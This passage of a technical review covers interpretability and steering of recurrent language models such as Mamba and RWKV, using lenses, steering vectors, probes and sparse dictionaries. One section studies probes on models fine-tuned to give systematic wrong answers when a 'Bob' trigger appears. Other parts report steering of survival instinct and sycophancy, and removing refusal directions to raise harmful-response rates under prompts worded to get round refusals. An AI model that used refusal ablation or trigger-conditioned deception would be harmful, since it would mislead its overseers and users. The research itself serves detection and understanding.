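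$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x^{(\ell)})=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x^{(\ell)}+b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the translator until the decoded probabilities resemble the model's final ones. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the loss as the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

These formulas apply as long as each layer normalises its input and adds its output to a shared stream, so $F_\ell$ can be attention, a selective recurrence or RWKV's time mixing. Mamba and RWKV both meet this condition, so Paulo and colleagues expected the tuned lens to work on them, and it did. In every model they tried, it had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

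The logit lens has much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV-4's because Mamba's embeddings are tied, so one matrix both turns tokens into vectors and turns vectors into scores. Before the first layer, the residual stream is just the current token's vector $e_i$, and the lens scores each token j by the dot product of $e_j$ with $e_i$ (after normalisation). Token i itself usually scores highest, so the lens repeats the input instead of predicting the next token.

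The tuned lens also decodes the input tokens in the early layers of Mamba-130M. At every size, its perplexity was higher in Mamba than in Pythia or RWKV at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect the tied embeddings here too. That explanation is less obvious than for the logit lens, because the tuned lens's translator can map the current token's vector to a different one. Training a Mamba with separate embedding and unembedding matrices would test it.

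The tuned lens's translator can combine every residual coordinate with every other, as can the linear maps used to study factual recall, so a working tuned lens doesn't provide evidence about individual coordinates.

### Concepts needed along the way

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which may not include the steps that led to it. For example, to name the country north of the state that contains the Space Needle, a model may first have to represent Seattle, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether lenses can recover such intermediate concepts from Mamba.

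They used a Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained translator with an average derivative. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream at the current and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 texts. The same calculation also gives a lens for the recurrent state. Each lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and its score depends on the best rank the known concept reaches at any layer. The score is 1 if that rank is first, about 0.5 if it is tenth, and 0 if it is below the hundredth.

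| Task in Mamba-2 2.7B | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens on the residual stream | Jacobian lens on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Several languages | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 |
| Correcting typos | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 |

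The state lens did best on all six tasks. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's entries before applying the lens, no score exceeded 0.17, so the size of the state alone doesn't explain the result. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on only three tasks in Mamba-2, compared with five in Pythia-2.8B. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the next token doesn't carry over reliably to intermediate concepts.

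On the Space Needle question, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 at every layer for part of the question and returned at the final token. The persistence in the state is consistent with how a Mamba-2 head works, since its single decay rate shrinks a stored vector without changing its direction. But the state lens also beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six tasks in Mamba-1, where unequal decay rates do change the vector's direction, so a fixed lens can still work there. Not every concept persists like "Seattle". In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never reached the state lens's top 100.

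### Steering with a difference of means

A lens only observes. Steering adds a direction to the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, activation addition takes the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs. Paulo and colleagues used the second method. For a behaviour z, they computed

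$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}[x^{(\ell)}\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[x^{(\ell)}\mid \text{not } z]$$

and added a multiple of it, usually between −3 and 3, to the residual stream. The prompts were questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which displayed the behaviour. In one, the user proposes to make the model speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. The averages came from the activations at the answer letter.

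The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or change), hallucination, a preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Paulo and colleagues first fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV-5 and BTLM on chat data, and used the chat version of Llama 2.

Steering worked best in the middle layers of every model. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had little effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. At the larger size, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV-5 than in Llama 2, but its effect on RWKV-5 was more predictable. Llama 2's behaviour did not always keep changing in the same direction as the steering multiplier increased.

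The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is too small to rank the architectures. The two figures are for different behaviours, and each is the largest effect at any layer, which favours models with more layers. Paulo and colleagues also did not normalise the steering vectors, so a multiplier of 2 can change the activations more in one model than in another. They report no control using random vectors of equal length.

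### Where to measure the difference

The weak effect on refusal may have come from the place where Paulo and colleagues measured their averages. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared a direction from the accumulated residual stream with one from a layer's fresh output, before the model adds it to the stream. They tested both on prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, and counted how often a judge model rated the response as harmful:

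| Where the direction came from | Where they added it | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The same direction worked about equally well in either place, so its source mattered more than where it was applied. The 100% figure is misleading because steering with the residual direction mostly broke Falcon-Mamba's output into repetitive text, which the judge counted as harmful. In a narrow range of low strengths, the residual direction could also restore refusals without this breakdown.

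Because averages add, the two kinds of direction have a simple relationship. If $\delta_k$ is the difference of means in layer k's fresh output and $v_0$ is the difference in the embeddings, then

$$v_\ell=v_0+\sum_{k<\ell}\delta_k$$

The residual direction therefore contains every difference that earlier layers wrote, even differences in topic or wording that have little to do with refusal. Steering strongly along it shifts all of these at once. This is a plausible reason for the breakdown, though Bosco and Srinivasan did not isolate this cause.

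Fresh-output directions also worked in the two other recurrent designs tested. The rate fell from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6, on only 40 prompts, and from 31.7% to 5.0% at the Mamba layers of the hybrid Zamba2. In all these tests, steering was applied only when a detector fired. The detector and steering together did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired, so the results are more useful for locating the direction than for making models safer.

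*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* multiplies selected activation coordinates instead of adding a direction. Multiplying cannot introduce a signal into a coordinate whose value is zero.

### Steering through the recurrent state

Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of means in the recurrent state and added it there, which changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV-5. In one demonstration, they built a state vector from a single pair of instructions, one to use French and one to write in English. They added half of this vector to RWKV-5's state just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs, and it wrote the story in French. The state carries the edit forward, and the first French words also make the model more likely to continue in French.

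Steering the residual stream and the state together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, however, adding the state vector slightly reduced the effect. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the two edits overlap. A change to the residual stream alters the input to every later layer's recurrence, so it already changes what those layers store.

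Measuring the effect as a change in probability could produce the same pattern even without any overlap. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.80 and each edit independently adds 1 to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Either edit alone raises the probability to 0.92, a gain of 0.12. Both together raise it to 0.97, a gain of 0.17 instead of 0.24, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reporting the effects in log-odds would distinguish this ceiling from a real interaction.

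Wang and Reid provide a larger test. Their prompts ask for a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit tries to replace the model's answer with another one, for example Canada with Brazil. With a and b for the lens directions of the old and new words, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$x'=x+|x\cdot a|\,(b-a)$$

The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes towards the new word. The edit counts as successful if that word moves from outside the model's top ten predictions into the top five.

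| Model | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 93% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 (hybrid) | 97% | 79% | 100% |

Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded less than 3% of the time, so the effect of these state edits depends on their direction. Making both edits together raised the success rate in three models and lowered it in Mamba-3. Because the success rates were so close to 100%, the small gains are weak evidence about whether the two edits act independently.

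Wang and Reid also ran a harder test than getting the model to name a concept. They edited an intermediate concept and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For example, replacing "elephant" with "snake" in a question about noses should make the answer "tongue". In Mamba-3, editing only the state gave the required answer in 16 of 90 cases, one of which was already right without the edit. Editing the residual stream, with or without the state, never did. When both were edited, the model usually named the new concept, answering "snake" instead of "tongue". State edits worked in only 1 of 90 cases in Mamba-1 and 2 of 90 in Mamba-2, although lenses recover many concepts from their states. Other researchers have edited the state using entries from a learned dictionary instead of averages or lens directions.

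### Probes on a model trained to mislead

With the third method, Paulo and colleagues tested whether a model's activations reveal the right answer when its output is wrong. They fine-tuned Mamba-2.8b and BTLM on eleven tasks, including arithmetic, answering science questions and judging the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob".

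The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream using only easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe that only predicted the model's output would fail this test, because the output is unreliable on those questions. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is chance).

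| Probe | Mamba-2.8b | BTLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrasting pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (unsupervised) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive clustering (unsupervised) | 0.71 | 0.68 |

(For logistic regression on pairs, the paper's summary table gives BTLM 0.52, but its results for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

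On average, probes transferred slightly better in Mamba than in the transformer, but scores varied widely by task. The difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment and about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. Mamba's own answers to hard modular addition scored only 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt, so there was little knowledge for a probe to find.

The last two probes in the table don't use the correct answers. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. When Paulo and colleagues trained it on Alice's and Bob's prompts together, its score fell to 0.54 in both models, while contrastive clustering fell only to 0.69 in Mamba and 0.66 in BTLM. One likely reason is that Bob's answers are consistent too. A direction for "what Bob would say" also gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, so training without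 labels doesn't favor the direction for the truth over it.

Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect when the model was in its misleading mode. They collected the probe outputs from all layers into one vector per question, fitted a normal distribution to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, and flagged questions whose vectors lay far from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba, depending on the probe, and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM.

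### Readable information that the model may not use

Later work has tested whether recurrent models use the information that probes find. Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes on Falcon-Mamba to tell harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones. A probe on the step sizes had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the layer's output and under 0.80 for the vectors B and C. B and C have only 16 entries each in this design, so a probe on them has far fewer inputs. When the researchers fixed the step sizes at a constant value, the model refused as before, so refusal didn't depend on the information the step sizes carried.

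*Beyond State Capacity* found the opposite for retrieval. It tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that name a person and then list many people with their phone numbers, so the model has to pick out that person's entry as it reads. Linear probes could identify the relevant entry from the residual stream only after nearly ten layers, and from the step sizes only several layers after that. Adding the word "target" in front of the entry made it identifiable within one or two layers and improved retrieval.

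The researchers then copied the step sizes of only the phone number's ten digit tokens from the run with the marker to the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. The probes had found a signal that the model needs, and the interventions showed that it usually arrives too late. Mamba-2 has one step size per head, so this is also one of the few causal results about quantities belonging to identifiable parts of the layer, though each swap changed all the heads at once.

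Probes on the recurrent state have given less consistent results. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the final state of Mamba-130M over its 16 state indices and trained a small neural network on the result. When tested on whether sentences were grammatical, the network gave the same answer for all 1,043. They attribute this to the state vectors pointing in almost the same direction whatever the text (average cosine similarity 0.9999).

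The state still contains usable information. A probe on the same averaged vectors classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy, compared with 84% for the model's ordinary outputs. Averaging over state indices is also hard to justify in Mamba-1, because the scale of each slot is arbitrary and a slot with large values can dominate the average. *Beyond State Capacity* kept all the entries of the state separate, and its probes could identify which of 20 professions a person had.

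The best layer to probe may also depend on the architecture. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes worked best on the middle layers of most models, but the small hybrid Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M showed a different pattern.

### Do these results favour directions over channels?

The three methods transfer because Mamba and RWKV share the transformer's residual stream, and their success shows that useful directions exist there. It doesn't show that those directions are sparse. A difference of means in Mamba-2.8b has 2,560 entries, and Paulo and colleagues do not report how many of them matter. One simple measure of the spread of a vector v is

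$$\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

which equals 1 if a single coordinate holds the whole vector and 2,560 if all coordinates contribute equally. A value near 1 would mean that steering "along a direction" was really steering one coordinate.

Different methods can also find different directions for the same behaviour. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan found that amplifying the direction of the probe that best detected harmful requests did not control refusal, but amplifying the difference of means did. For example, suppose a behaviour raises two uncorrelated coordinates by 1 each, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The difference of means is (1, 1). Linear discriminant analysis divides each entry by its variance, which gives (1, 100). This probe puts almost all its weight on the second coordinate because it is much more reliable, even though the behaviour changes both equally.

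Bosco and Srinivasan's strongest evidence for directions comes from transferring them between models. They fitted a rotation that aligned the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts. With this rotation, a probe trained on Llama detected harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba as accurately as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, with an average AUROC of 0.95 on categories of harm held out of training. Removing Llama's rotated refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of harmful responses from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction left it at 9.0%. The difference was smaller in RWKV-6, where the share was 54.7% after removing the refusal direction and 32.3% after removing a random one. Two models can therefore share a direction even if their coordinates differ, and the better cross-model matching of dictionary features also suggests this.

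Wang and Reid's study of Mamba-2's residual stream comes closest to a direct comparison with single coordinates. Coordinate 2107 is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate. Removing it throughout the middle layers changed all 37 answers that the model had got right. Mamba-3 has a similar coordinate, but in Mamba-1 and the Nemotron hybrid, removing the largest coordinate left most correct answers unchanged.

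Coordinate 2107 accounts for about 85% of the stream's squared length, and each layer normalises the length of its input. Removing the coordinate would therefore make normalisation enlarge all the others by a factor of about 1/√0.15, or 2.6. That could ruin the computation whatever the coordinate represents, so such a result doesn't establish that it holds essential knowledge. The outlier also shows that training can make one residual coordinate much larger than the rest, even though Mamba's equations treat them all alike.

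Wang and Reid then removed up to ten lens directions at each token, chosen to capture as much of the activation as possible. The model kept 22 of its 37 correct answers. Removing ten of the largest coordinates after 2107 also left 22, so the directions had no advantage. When they excluded coordinate 2107 from the lens before choosing the directions, the model kept only 12. This result favours directions, but the sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Removing ten directions from the recurrent state left all 37 answers unchanged, even though the state lens had recovered concepts best.

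Even this comparison leaves out the inner channels, which Mamba's arithmetic does treat as separate units. Researchers could repeat the Alice and Bob test on these channels after the gate. They would choose the best single channel on Alice's easy questions, then compare it on Bob's hard ones with a probe that uses all 5,120 channels. Dictionary features would belong in the same test, because steering with SAEs has shown no clear advantage over simpler methods in comparable settings, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*.

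## Can dictionary features be learned for the recurrent state and for a layer's computation?

Researchers have begun to train sparse dictionaries on both the recurrent state and a layer's computation, with mixed results. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) replaced a layer's update to its memory with a learned entry. At 92.4% of the positions tested in Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Mamba-2, this disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the update. The figure was 88.1% in Mamba-2 but only 45.3% in RWKV-7, and doing better than deletion is an easy test. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a 2026 blog post, imitates whole Mamba layers with sparse features and traces one feature through a small model. With either method, researchers still need to describe what happens channel by channel.

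### What does a residual-stream SAE miss?

The SAEs that matched well between Mamba and Pythia describe the residual stream, the vector that passes between layers. What a layer writes to its recurrent state need not appear there. In a Mamba-2 head, each token adds $B_t c_t^\top$ to the state, and the layer's output depends on what $C_t$ reads from it. Suppose the state has two indices, with $B_t = (1, 0)$ and $C_t = (0, 1)$. The token writes $c_t$ to the first index and reads from the second, so $c_t$ doesn't affect the output at that token, except through the term that bypasses the state. An SAE on the residual stream after the layer therefore can't detect the write at that token, but a token a hundred positions later can still read the content if its read vector is $(1, 0)$.

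Wang and colleagues found a real case in Mamba-130M. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Their method, path patching, is a form of activation patching that lets a change reach the output only along chosen routes. They used 128 random sequences for each of five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens, and measured the change in B's output score:

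| What they replaced | Change in B's score |
|---|---|
| State of layer 17, just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| State of layer 20 | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Layer 17's input to the recurrence, at B | about 0 |
| Layer 17's input to the recurrence, one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Layer 17's input to the convolution, at B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Layer 17's input to the convolution, one token after B | −0.1 to 0.3 |

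Layer 17 therefore stores B one token late. In a separate test with a different first A, replacing the convolution's input at that A lowered B's score by 8.3 to 11.4. The convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and the recurrence stores the combination. (Layer 12 also had an effect of about −2 at the two longest distances, larger than layer 20's, although the paper treats it as mostly irrelevant.) Wang and colleagues saw the same delay when Mamba had to complete a sentence such as "Mark gave a computer to" with the right name, but they do not know why it occurs.

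The last row of the table shows the problem for a residual-stream SAE. At the token where the write happens, the information about B comes from the previous token through the convolution, not from the residual stream entering the layer. Someone inspecting the active features at that token would therefore see the wrong word. The patching also doesn't show which channels within the layer carry the information, because it replaced all 1,536 inner channels at once.

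### How does WriteSAE learn matrix-shaped entries?

WriteSAE, published in May 2026, trains a dictionary on the recurrent state itself. Young worked mainly with Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, developed from Mamba-2, and which the Qwen3.5 hybrid models use. With a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and two numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, each head updates its state by

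$$S_t=\alpha_t\big(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top\big)S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ scales down the whole memory, the bracket removes part of what the head had stored under this key, and the last term writes the new value. That term is an outer product, so its entry (i, j) is the key's coordinate i times the value's coordinate j. For example, the key (1, 2) and the value (3, 4) give a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), so the matrix has rank one.

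The dictionary's entries have the same form, $p_i r_i^\top$. Each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix, so an entry needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Young ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens, saved the states, and trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 entries for each head. The encoder gives every entry an activation $a_i$ and keeps the 32 largest. With M for the average state, the loss is

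$$\mathcal L=\Big\lVert (S_t-M)-\sum_{i\in\mathrm{Top}\,32}a_i\,p_ir_i^\top\Big\rVert^2+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{dead}}$$

The second term is meant to revive entries that have stopped firing. It had limited success, since only 316 of the 2,048 entries in the main head fired on held-out text.

A layer can use a query to read any matrix of the right size, so it is mathematically possible to replace an update with an ordinary SAE entry reshaped into a matrix. Young argues that this doesn't work because such an entry need not have rank one. Restricting entries to rank one does make each one easy to compare with a single update, because it has one key side and one value side. But the restriction raised the reconstruction error by 8% in layer 1, 4% in layer 9 and 75% in layer 17, compared with unrestricted matrices.

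The loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the state, which has accumulated over many tokens. It has no term for the current token's update, although Young's main test concerns a single update.

### The replacement test

At a token where the dictionary is active, Young takes the most active entry i and swaps it for the model's own write:

$$S'_t=S_t-\beta_t k_tv_t^\top+a_i\,p_ir_i^\top$$

The model then continues as usual, and the KL divergence measures how far its output probabilities are from those of the unmodified run. One control deletes the write without replacing it, and the other inserts a random entry at the same strength.

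| Model and layer | Positions | Entry beats deletion | Median KL, entry | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 1 | 1,500 | 93.9% | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 9 | 1,851 | 91.2% | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 17 | 1,500 | 92.3% | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| Mamba-2 370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 88.1% | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 |

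The 92.4% figure is for the three Gated DeltaNet layers together. At 89.5% of those positions, the learned entry did the least damage and the random one the most. Averaging over 87 entries gives 89.8%, so the result doesn't depend on a few very active entries. In layer 9, the rate ranged from 82.6% to 93.2% across the 15 heads whose dictionaries were active, so it doesn't depend on a single head either.

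### Why is beating deletion a weak standard?

Flatten the write into a vector of length 1, and suppose that the damage grows with the squared distance from it. Deleting the write then costs 1. If the entry has strength a and its cosine similarity with the write is s, replacing the write costs

$$1-2as+a^2$$

This is below 1 when a is between 0 and 2s. An entry with a cosine of 0.1 and a strength of 0.1 gives 0.99, so it does better than deletion even though it restores only 1% of what was lost.

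Close resemblance to the write does not explain why Young's replacements succeed, since most entries are far from the writes they replace. In the main Gated DeltaNet head, a group of 222 entries has a typical cosine of 0.26 with the write. With optimal scaling, such an entry would recover 0.26², or about 7%, of the write's squared length. The other 94 active entries have cosines near zero, yet the two groups beat deletion almost equally often, at 91.4% and 89.0%. In Mamba-2, the correlation between an entry's cosine and its success rate was 0.01.

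Young examined one of the poorly aligned entries in more detail. At its natural strength, which is small, the entry did less damage than deletion at about 93% of positions. Scaled up to the full size of the write, it did about 13 times as much damage as deletion.

The share of the damage from deleting the write that the learned entry undoes is a more informative measure. Judging by the medians in the table, it is 27%, 63% and 29% in the three Gated DeltaNet layers and 40% in Mamba-2. In layer 9, deleting the write changed the model's top prediction at 63% to 70% of positions, depending on the group of entries. Inserting the learned entry instead still changed it at 40% to 42%, so the entry is a rough substitute for the write.

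A simpler method also did about as well as WriteSAE in Gated DeltaNet. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state, took the strongest outer product in its reconstruction and scaled it to the size of the write. Swapping this in beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. The strongest outer product summarises the whole state, so the swap may succeed by restoring something typical of the head's memory rather than what this token contributed. In a smaller test on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better than the simpler method (82.9% against 76.3%). Inserting the head's average write would be a useful control in both models, because an entry specific to the token should do better than the average.

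### Failures in other models

The test result was near chance in three other cases. In a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model, learned entries beat deletion at 45.3% of 6,591 positions, and the simpler method did so at 47.8%. The paper's discussion nevertheless states that entries beat deletion in RWKV-7 overall. In layer 12 of Qwen3.5-4B, which also uses Gated DeltaNet, the rate was 48% of 600 positions. In DeltaNet, an older version of Gated DeltaNet without the fading factor, it was 48.3% of 395 positions.

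The Qwen3.5-4B dictionary reconstructed its states with about a quarter of the error of the smaller Qwen model's dictionary, so insufficient training doesn't explain the failure. Young concludes that reconstructing the state and matching the write are different goals, and proposes training on the write directly.

DeltaNet is an even clearer case. Six of its entries matched the model's writes almost perfectly, with a typical cosine of 0.997, but the replacement failed. Young argues that without fading, every write stays in memory, so the entry learns the writes' common direction instead of what the current token adds.

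Changing what the model writes is a harder test than limiting damage. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young edited the memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of a normal write. Words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. No words appeared from three other groups that the model had ranked much lower. This result provides little evidence about the dictionary, because Young calculated the edit's direction from the model's output weights rather than from a learned entry. All the rates for the successful group are multiples of a third, which suggests that the 300 trials contain far fewer independent cases. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2 over 3,600 trials.

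Young did use dictionary entries and found a smaller but more relevant effect. While Qwen3.5-4B wrote, Young amplified selected entries in layer 9 that fire at the ends of sentences. Across 40 prompts, the average number of line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 at the best of four strengths. At the highest strength it was 13.4, compared with 19.0 for random entries amplified equally. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words through layer 12 failed, and the dictionary there contained no entry that clearly distinguished proper nouns from other words.

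### Do the same entries come back?

Under 1% of WriteSAE's entries reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9 when Young retrained the dictionary from another random seed. The sizes of the well-aligned and poorly aligned groups were much more stable, varying by 4% to 12%. Young describes one entry that fires at punctuation beside list numbers and another that fires on parts of newly introduced names, but a retrained dictionary would probably contain neither in the same form.

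This looks far worse than the 30% to 42% of features that Paulo and Belrose found to be shared between ordinary SAEs, but the two thresholds are very different. The cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines of their parts:

$$\cos\big(pr^\top,\,p'r'^\top\big)=\cos(p,p')\,\cos(r,r')$$

If both parts have a cosine of 0.9 with their counterparts, the matrices have a cosine of only 0.81 and don't count as a match. The figure also depends on whether Young included inactive entries in the total. If so, at most about 15% of the dictionary could have matched. The result still rules out treating a particular entry as a fixed part of the model. Counting matches among active entries at several thresholds would show how unstable the entries are.

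### Does the rank of the write explain the differences?

Young attributes the differences between models to the rank of their writes, with a dictionary aligning best when the rank is one. On this account, Gated DeltaNet writes rank-one matrices and has the highest typical cosine for its better-aligned entries, 0.262. RWKV-7 writes rank-two matrices and reaches 0.180. Mamba-2, which Young describes as writing a diagonal matrix, has the lowest, 0.0575.

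The description of Mamba-2 in Young's main text conflicts with the paper that introduced the model. Dao and Gu expand each token's input by the vector B, and their code multiplies every entry of B by every inner channel of the head. This gives a rank-one outer product, $B_t c_t^\top$. Mamba-2 restricts only the decay. Yang and colleagues also write the update as an outer product. So does *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which describes it as adding a key-value correlation to a fading state. Young's appendix is closer to these papers than to the main text, because its random control for Mamba-2 is an outer product.

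If Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet both write matrices of rank one, rank cannot explain the gap between cosines of 0.262 and 0.0575. Rank also cannot explain why the cosine falls from 0.262 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.085 in the largest, since all the Qwen3.5 models tested use the same kind of write.

The low figure for Mamba-2 may instead come from a dictionary of the wrong shape. The head's state is a 128 by 64 matrix with 8,192 elements, 64 of them on the diagonal. If the elements of the outer product that the model writes are all of similar size, the diagonal holds about 1/128 of its squared length. A diagonal dictionary entry could then have a cosine of at most about √(1/128), or 0.088, with that outer product. The observed 0.0575 is not far below that limit. Retraining the Mamba-2 dictionary with outer products and repeating the test would show whether shape is the cause.

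Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 do differ in what they erase. Rearranging Gated DeltaNet's update gives

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\big(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

The layer writes the difference between the new value and what it already holds under that key. Young's test removes only the part with $v_t$, so deletion still erases the old value but puts nothing in its place. Mamba-2 does not erase selectively, so after deletion its older memory fades as usual. The 92.4% and 88.1% figures therefore compare the learned entries with deletions that have different effects. In RWKV-7, the layer can erase under one key and write under another, so the total change can have rank two.

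### What can a decoder recover from Mamba's state?

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder without a sparse dictionary to find out which words Mamba's memory loses. A frozen Mamba model processes a text, and a second Mamba is trained to reproduce the text, starting from the first one's final memory. This memory consists of the recurrent state and the few recent inputs that the convolution keeps.

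For Mamba-130M, the overlap between the original and the copy (ROUGE F1) was 98.6% for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0% for 128 and 66.6% for 256. The shortest texts reveal little about the recurrence, since the convolution alone spans four tokens. At 256 tokens, the losses were very uneven:

| Text or token type, Mamba-130M | Result at 256 tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7% overlap |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6% overlap |
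| Random number tokens | 0.5% overlap |
| Numbers in news articles | 50.8% omitted |
| Names of organisations in news articles | 35.8% omitted |

A 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted only 22.7% of the numbers and 12.3% of the organisations. Tweets in African American Vernacular English were reproduced less accurately than matching tweets in Standard American English (59.7% against 65.3%). Hossain and colleagues link some of these losses to how rarely words appear in the training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times.

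The state may contain a word that the decoder fails to reproduce, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Because the decoder learned from ordinary text, it may also guess common words that the state barely records and do badly on random numbers. A correctly copied word is stronger evidence of what the state contains than a missing one, at least when the word is hard to guess from context.

The method shows what the state contains, but not which channels or directions contain it. It could still test state dictionaries better than average reconstruction error does. Researchers could rebuild a state from its dictionary entries, run the trained decoder on it and check which words are missing from the output. This would reveal the loss of every number in the text, for example, which a low average error could hide.

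### MambaCoders: imitating a whole layer

Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so its sparse features describe what the layer computes. In transformers, researchers train transcoders on MLPs, which handle each token separately. Mamba has no MLP, so the blog post trains its "MambaCoders" on the whole block:

$$\mathrm{MC}(x_t)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x_t+b_{\mathrm{enc}})+b_{\mathrm{dec}}\approx\mathrm{Block}(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

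The block's output depends on all the tokens so far, while the MambaCoder receives only the current one. This matters most in the first layer, whose input is just the token's embedding. The MambaCoder there must give the same output for the word "so" whatever came before it. The restriction is less severe in later layers, where the residual stream already carries some context. The post says that its features cannot separate mixing between tokens from mixing between channels, but calls this a minor problem because most information moves between tokens before the last layer.

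The demonstration uses a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". When a sentence about eating toast for breakfast comes first, it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 activates strongly. Artificially activating this feature on "I'm so" alone changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". Activating it also introduced food or cooking into each of four stories that began "Once upon a time".

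To find out what activates the feature, the post goes back to single channels. It unrolls the recurrence into the hidden attention described earlier and treats each channel as a separate attention head. In the notation used here for Mamba-1, the contribution of token j through inner channel e to a later feature i is

$$\big(W_o^\top w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\big)_e\;\mathrm{SiLU}(z_{t,e})\;M^{(e)}_{t,j}\;c_{j,e}$$

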